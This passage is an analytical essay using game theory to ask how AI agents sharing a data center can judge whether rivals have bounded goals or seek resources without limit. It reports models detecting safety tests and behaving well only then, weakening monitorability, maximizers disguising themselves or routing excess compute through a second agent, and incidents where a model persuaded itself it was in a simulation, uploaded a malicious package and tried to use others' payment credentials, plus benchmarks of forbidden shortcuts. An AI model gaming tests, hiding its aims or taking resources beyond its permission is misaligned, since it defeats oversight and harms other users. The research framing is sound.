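An AI agent can offer evidence about its goals that no government can. If a program buys compute until it holds 10 units and contains no other instruction to buy, any rival can read its code and confirm that it is bounded. This requires the owner to publish the code and someone to confirm that the published version is the one running. Most current agents are harder to check because they run on large language models. Their behavior comes from billions of numerical weights, none of which specifies a goal, and from instructions and tools that their owners can change.

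A rival can also run a copy of such a model and see what it does instead of reading it, as in the work on agents that simulate one another. But this is a test, and OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested, and a model that notices may behave as the testers hope instead of as it would in ordinary use.

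Suppose a bounded agent is 80 percent confident that a rival is also bounded, and needs to be 90 percent confident before it will show restraint. It gives the rival five tests. A bounded rival would pass them all, while a maximizer would have a 50 percent chance of failing each test it didn't recognize. If a maximizer would recognize none of the tests, five passes raise the agent's confidence to 99 percent. If it would recognize nine in ten and behave well in those, five passes raise confidence only to 84 percent, and the agent needs sixteen to reach 90 percent. If it would recognize every test, passes don't raise confidence at all.

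In Kydd's terms, a test that a model recognizes is a first round with almost no stakes, so a maximizer loses almost nothing by imitating a bounded agent. A bounded model may also notice the test and behave as it would have anyway, so noticing it is not itself a sign of bad aims. But the bounded model's good conduct then no longer distinguishes it from a maximizer.

Other agents can also watch a model at work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term *monitorability* for how far observers can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well. Developers often have one model review another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests suggest several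 of the properties such monitoring relies on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

These findings concern oversight by people with good access to the model. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, covers audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. A payroll agent assessing another agent can usually only watch what that agent does, probably without seeing its written reasoning. Rival agents are unlikely to find the task easy if developers, who have better access, find it harder each year.

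All this supports plex's objection that unbounded aims are easier to conceal than to detect. In a published conversation with plex, Audrey Tang mentioned a game by the researcher Shahar Avin in which the first few moves of a cooperator and a defector can look the same. Tang hoped public dashboards measuring AI's effects on communities would expose any divergence from what people want. Plex thought the dashboards would help for a while, until systems became capable enough to keep the measurements looking good while things went wrong elsewhere.

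Neither of them measured how hard detection or concealment is, and the comparison probably depends on what an observer is trying to detect. An agent's aim may be very hard to see, but deterrence by detection requires someone to notice a theft of compute, which leaves a trace on a meter.

### Track records and limits

A long record of good behavior avoids some of the weaknesses of a test because the stakes were real. It is most informative when many copies of one model are working. If a maximizer runs as a thousand copies and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught in some abuse, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is caught. That one case would expose the rest if other agents know which model each copy runs on.

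The record also has to be public. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that peaceful players can fall into lasting conflict when each side may privately misread the other. If both sides see the same misleading evidence, cooperation eventually returns. In a data center, a shared log with occasional errors may therefore build more trust than more accurate records that each agent keeps private.

Even a perfect public record shows only how the agent behaved at the stakes it has faced. Suppose the largest temptation so far was worth 1 unit and the next will be worth 100. In Kydd's two-round model λ is then 0.01, and a maximizer would have behaved well in the first round unless its rivals' trust in it was below 0.5 percent. The record also covers only one version of the agent. Plex worried that a company using one generation of a model to build the next might accidentally remove some of what made the earlier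 one safe.

If a data center can verify that a neighbor holds no more than a certain amount of compute, other agents know how much damage the neighbor can do without having to know its motives. Suppose such a limit reduces the worst loss from exploitation from 9 to 1. The trust threshold then falls from 90 percent to 50 percent, so an agent that thinks 20 percent of its rivals are maximizers can show restraint without learning anything more about them.

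An agent that accepts such a limit voluntarily also reveals something about its goal. Suppose an agent needs 10 units, keeps another 10 in reserve, and signs a contract that gives anything it acquires beyond 20 to a common pool. A bounded agent gives up only some extra protection, while a maximizer that expected to reach 100 units would give up 80. Restraint in Kydd's first round exposes an agent to its rival, but an agent that signs this contract keeps its reserve whatever its rival does, so even a very distrustful agent could sign. As with Tang's resource caps, however, a maximizer could evade the contract by having a second agent hold anything beyond the 20 units.

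Some bounded agents may not want to prove that they are bounded. Yoder distinguishes reassurance, in which states try to show that their goals are compatible, from coercive bargaining, in which they exaggerate the conflict between their goals to gain leverage. A payroll agent negotiating over next month's electricity might want its neighbors to think it will fight for every unit. If it proves that it needs only 10 units, it calms neighbors that would have hoarded out of fear, but a maximizer learns how much it can demand before the agent has a reason to resist.

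## What an agent should believe about the share

If a payroll agent's neighbors can't or won't prove that they are bounded, the agent has to act on an estimate of how many are maximizers. The implications of even an accurate estimate depend on how many rivals the agent has and how similar they are to one another.

### Many rivals and many copies

Suppose the payroll agent has 100 rivals, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being a maximizer. The chance that all 100 are bounded is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, which leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one maximizer. If a single maximizer could inflict the full loss, and the agent's trust threshold is 0.9, the agent must be 90 percent sure that all 100 are bounded before it restrains itself. It can then tolerate a maximizer share of only about 0.1 percent, compared with 10 percent if it had one rival.

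Now suppose the 100 rivals are copies of one model, and the model alone determines their aims. Then either all are bounded or all are maximizers, so the chance of facing any maximizer falls back to 1 percent, and the agent can again tolerate a share of 10 percent. The table adds two cases in between, in which copies of a model share aims and the aims of different models are independent.

| The 100 rivals | Chance of at least one maximizer | Chance that most are maximizers | Largest tolerable share |
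|---|---|---|---|
| 100 different models | 63% | practically zero | 0.1% |
| 10 models, 10 copies each | 9.6% | practically zero | 1.0% |
| 3 models, about 33 copies each | 3.0% | 0.03% | 3.5% |
| 1 model, 100 copies | 1% | 1% | 10% |

Every row has an average of one maximizer. When rivals resemble one another, the agent is less likely to face any maximizers but more likely to face a great many. This helps an agent deciding alone whether to hold back, but it hurts a majority that hopes to contain the maximizers. Ninety-nine bounded agents may be able to contain one maximizer, but nobody can contain a hundred maximizers if the maximizers are the majority.

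A copy can also treat its own goal as evidence about its rivals. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* assumes that the motives of different states are uncorrelated, and Kydd finds it hard to see why greedy and peaceful states should rationally draw different conclusions from the same public information. Copies do have a reason to, because a rival may be running the same model. Suppose 5 percent of models are maximizers, and a rival has an even chance of running the same model as the payroll agent. The payroll agent knows that it is bounded, so it puts the chance that the rival is a maximizer at 2.5 percent. A maximizer in its place would put that chance at 52.5 percent.

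Resemblance between agents may also make talk more useful. Acharya and Ramsay cite an example by Baliga and Morris in which messages from one side can bring about some cooperation when the players' types are correlated. Correlation doesn't help in Acharya and Ramsay's own model, where the players are uncertain about conditions they share. It also doesn't help an agent that can't tell which model a rival runs, or whose rivals' owners have given them very different instructions.

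### How accumulation raises suspicion

When rivals are copies, evidence about one is evidence about all of them, so a single alarming act can change what an agent believes about the whole data center. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* showed that arms buildups can make even perfectly rational states more afraid of each other, an effect scholars have often blamed on psychological bias.

In Kydd's model, each of two states is either greedy or a security seeker. Each privately gathers intelligence about the other's motives, and this intelligence is right more often than not. A state becomes trusting if its intelligence suggests the other is a security seeker, and fearful if it suggests the other is greedy. The states then choose whether to build arms, and may go to war afterwards. In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, fearful security seekers build but trusting ones don't. A state that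 sees its rival build can therefore rule out that the rival is a trusting security seeker, and should think it more likely that the rival is greedy.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *s* be the probability that an agent assigns to its rival being a maximizer, and *f* the fraction of bounded agents that accumulate. If maximizers always accumulate, an agent that sees its rival do so should raise the probability to

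*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

Suppose *s* is 5 percent. Out of 1,000 rivals, 50 are maximizers, and all of them accumulate. If 5 percent of the 950 bounded agents also accumulate, that adds about 48, so a rival that accumulates is 51 percent likely to be a maximizer. If half of the bounded agents accumulate, they add 475, and the probability is under 10 percent.

| Bounded agents that accumulate, *f* | Suspicion after seeing a rival accumulate |
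|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

Hoarding is the strongest evidence of a maximizer when bounded agents seldom hoard. Once fear has led all the bounded agents to hoard too, an agent can't tell from its rivals' hoarding whether any of them was ever a maximizer. If it thought 5 percent of them were maximizers, it will still think so after watching all of them stockpile compute. Schweller's argument that continued hoarding points to a real aggressor therefore works only while frightened agents are rare.

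An agent also has to estimate *f*, which depends on how many bounded agents are afraid, and partly on how many are afraid of *it*. This is why Kydd's states are uncertain about each other's motives and also about how the other sees their own. An agent that underestimates *f* will be too sure that a hoarding neighbor is a maximizer, a flaw also found in Acheson's reasoning about NATO. If half of the bounded agents are hoarding out of fear but the payroll agent thinks only 5 percent are, it will be 51 percent sure that a hoarding neighbor is a maximizer when it should be less than 10 percent sure.

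An explanation doesn't always help. Kydd mentions an interview in which the German kaiser said his navy was for use against Japan, a claim so implausible that it worsened relations with Britain.

Two agents can also see a rival do the same thing and end up disagreeing more about it. Suppose two bounded agents both start with *s* at 5 percent, and each receives a private report about the same rival that is wrong one time in twenty. The first gets a favorable report and lowers its suspicion to 0.3 percent, while the second gets an unfavorable one and raises its suspicion to 50 percent. They then watch the rival accumulate, which 5 percent of bounded agents would do. The first agent's suspicion rises to 5 percent and the second's to 95 percent. Neither has reasoned badly, but the first may keep restraining itself while the second starts to hoard.

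### When a mistake lasts

A mistaken suspicion may persist if it changes how both agents behave, because the evidence that should eventually correct it may never arrive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three problems. *Mistrust* is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, *misperception* is seeing its actions incorrectly, and *misunderstanding* is not knowing what the rival has seen or how far it trusts you. They think misunderstanding has received the least attention, and in their model it causes the most lasting damage.

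Suppose two bounded agents with the original payoffs meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. Each thinks the other is 5 percent likely to be a maximizer. An agent mistakes its rival's restraint for accumulation 1 percent of the time, but never makes the opposite mistake. Each agent looks only one round ahead, so the one that moves first restrains itself as long as it thinks the other is less than about 66 percent likely to be a maximizer.

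In the first round, the catalogue agent restrains itself, but the payroll agent misreads this as accumulation. The payroll agent's suspicion rises from 5 percent to 84 percent, and when its turn comes to move first, it accumulates.

If a shared log shows both agents what the payroll agent thought it saw, the catalogue agent understands why its neighbor has turned hostile. It doesn't become more suspicious, and it restrains itself again in the third round. The payroll agent has a 99 percent chance of seeing this correctly. If it does, it knows that its neighbor is bounded, since maximizers never restrain themselves in this model, and the quarrel ends.

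Without the log, the catalogue agent sees only that the payroll agent has accumulated. It allows that one of them may have misread the other, but it is still 73 percent sure the payroll agent is a maximizer, so it accumulates in the third round. The payroll agent learns nothing from this, because it expected even a bounded agent to retaliate. Its suspicion stays at 84 percent, and both agents accumulate forever after a single mistake in the first round.

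Agents that made more mistakes would escape this trap, because error would be a more plausible explanation for a neighbor's apparent lack of restraint. If they misread restraint 2 percent of the time, the catalogue agent would be only 57 percent sure that its neighbor was a maximizer, and it would restrain itself again. With these payoffs and a prior suspicion of 5 percent, a first-round mistake leads to permanent conflict if mistakes are rarer than about one in 75. With a prior suspicion of 1 percent, the threshold is about one in 400. Agents that believe maximizers are rarer are thus less likely to fall into this trap, as well as less likely to fear their rivals at the start.

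Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider players that remember only the last move they saw. Each player is one generation in a long line and knows that its group is in conflict, but not how the conflict began. The more chances the groups have had to start a conflict by accident, the less a player can infer from the conflict about either group, so eventually it is rational for one side to try peace again. In the example with one mistake in a hundred, this happens every third round. If mistakes are ten times rarer, each one does more damage to trust, and the agents try again only every 27 rounds. At least one of them then accumulates in 1.4 percent of rounds, down from 2.0 percent. However rare mistakes become, this figure never falls below about 1.3 percent.

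Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to the wars between Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives, which repeatedly broke out and died down after 1851. AI agents can lose their memories more abruptly than political parties can. A new version of the payroll agent might inherit a note that the catalogue agent is hostile, but no record of the misread log entry that prompted the note. It would do better to inherit either the full record or nothing about the catalogue agent.

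### Whether bounded goals stay bounded

Before an agent has seen its rivals act, it has to base its estimate on what it knows about how agents acquire and keep their goals. Plex doubted that bounded goals would last, and thought they would need strong guarantees covering every successor an AI might build.

A bounded agent could create a maximizer through carelessness. Suppose the payroll agent builds a helper to secure its electricity. The payroll agent cares only that the payroll runs, and a helper that always seeks more electricity would serve that goal. Unless the payroll agent foresees trouble, it has no reason to limit how much electricity the helper seeks. The payroll agent's own goal stays bounded, but the data center now has one more maximizer.

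An agent with a bounded goal may also accumulate without limit, because it can never be completely safe. The bound limits what it gathers only if gathering more reduces its utility in some way. Suppose the payroll agent's goal is worth 10, it has a 1 percent chance of failing, and each doubling of its reserve halves that chance. The first doubling is worth 0.05 to it, the next 0.025, and so on. If every doubling also reduces its utility by 0.01, it stops after three. If doubling takes no effort and uses up nothing it values, it never stops.

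The share's growth depends on how often goals drift in each direction. If 1 percent of bounded agents have an unbounded successor in each generation, and nothing reverses the change, 63 percent of lineages will be unbounded after 100 generations. If developers find and replace a fifth of the maximizers in each generation, the share levels off just below 5 percent. Plex may be right about the direction of drift, but nobody knows either rate.

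Many people expect AI agents to seek power because of *instrumental convergence*, the usefulness of resources for nearly any goal. Tarsney, whose theorem made this idea precise, also shows why it may reveal little about a particular agent. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that dreads one outcome and would be happy with any of the others prefers the first option, while an agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second. Both options give the agent a kind of power, so we can't predict which it will choose without knowing something about its goals.

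Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it is happy with most outcomes. A bounded agent is much like this, since it mainly wants protection against a few disasters. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power. It may reveal relatively little about agents in a crowded world, where even the strongest can't hope to dominate and seeking power is risky. A data center with a hundred similar agents is a crowded world, at least until one outgrows the rest.

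Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more skeptical. He points out that an agent can fail to pursue something useful to it, or can pursue it without going to catastrophic lengths. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Thorstad also objects to arguments that count possible goals. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of decision problems, for most possible goals an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states that an agent can move among but never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would choose to enter it. Either they would do so, which gives developers an easy way to prevent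 harm, or they would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same, in which case counting the options that a choice leaves open is a poor guide to what agents do. Developers also don't pick goals at random, so the fraction of *possible* goals that favor accumulation isn't an estimate of the share of maximizers among trained agents.

Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to assume a large share of maximizers. It is less reassuring about contagion, because it is directed at the claim that many agents would go so far as to disempower humanity. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an agent is a maximizer if it gains even slightly, on net, from accumulating. An agent that would not disempower humanity might still take unguarded compute.

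Thorstad's evidence about language models also has a weakness. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model that gives the right answer in conversation may act differently in the middle of a task.

### What AI systems have done

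Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It wrote that doing so on the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay. It then persuaded itself that it was probably in a simulation, and later uploaded the package.

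Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to buy a phone number with other people's payment credentials. When that failed, it found a free email service and went on with its task. It was seeking enough money for a phone number, which is a bounded goal. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited them, but found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercises.

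A bounded agent that takes what it needs from its neighbors can exploit the payroll agent as badly as a maximizer can, though it should stop once it has finished its task. When the payroll agent decides whether to restrain itself, it has to count these reckless bounded agents as well as maximizers, and the reckless bounded agents may be far more numerous. In a simulated replication of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models were willing to about 30 percent of the time. The models were instructed to hack something and ran without the usual safeguards, so the rates in ordinary work are probably far lower.

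Anthropic also tested how long a limit on a model's conduct lasts. When researchers replayed parts of the incident and reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once 90 percent of the time. If it took three more turns after the reminder, it stopped only 40 percent of the time. A limit that an owner writes into an agent's initial instructions may similarly become less effective over a long task.

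Two benchmarks from 2026 measure more ordinary behavior. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven leading models 2,800 system administration tasks and looked for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown beyond what a task requires. Taking computing time from other processes would be one warning sign. After correcting for errors by the AI judges, they estimated rates from zero to about 5 percent, depending on the model.

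In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. In one task, an agent whose cloud budget was running out could take credits from another team without approval. In another, an agent could submit a graphics-processor job under an account with a larger quota than its own. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent.

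Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. They took a shortcut in about 17 percent of their runs, while the other eight models did so in about 2 percent. These differences suggest that an agent's rivals are not independent draws, and that knowing which model a rival runs is quite useful. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, whereas telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

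These are rates of behavior, and they don't directly show what share of agents are maximizers. A rate of 5 percent could mean that one agent in twenty always takes too much, or that every agent does so one time in twenty. If bounded agents overreach one time in twenty, *f* is 5 percent, and an agent that was 5 percent sure a rival was a maximizer should become 51 percent sure after catching it overreaching. If the rival had no honest way to finish its work, *f* might be nearer 21 percent, and the agent should become only 20 percent sure. The payroll agent should therefore find out whether a neighbor was short of compute before concluding that it is a maximizer.

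Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of maximizers among AI agents, and testing more models would narrow down the share slowly. Suppose all ten models in *Instrumental Choices* are bounded. If 26 percent of all models were maximizers, ten chosen at random would still all be bounded about 5 percent of the time, so this result would be weak evidence against a share that large. An agent with 100 independent rivals and a trust threshold of 0.9 needs to know that the share is below 0.1 percent. To establish that with the same confidence, researchers would have to examine about 3,000 independently developed models and find no maximizers. If the agent's rivals all run on three models, it can tolerate a share of 3.5 percent, but confirming that would still require finding no maximizers among about 85 independent models. The agent would do better to learn as much as it can about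 the three models its rivals use.
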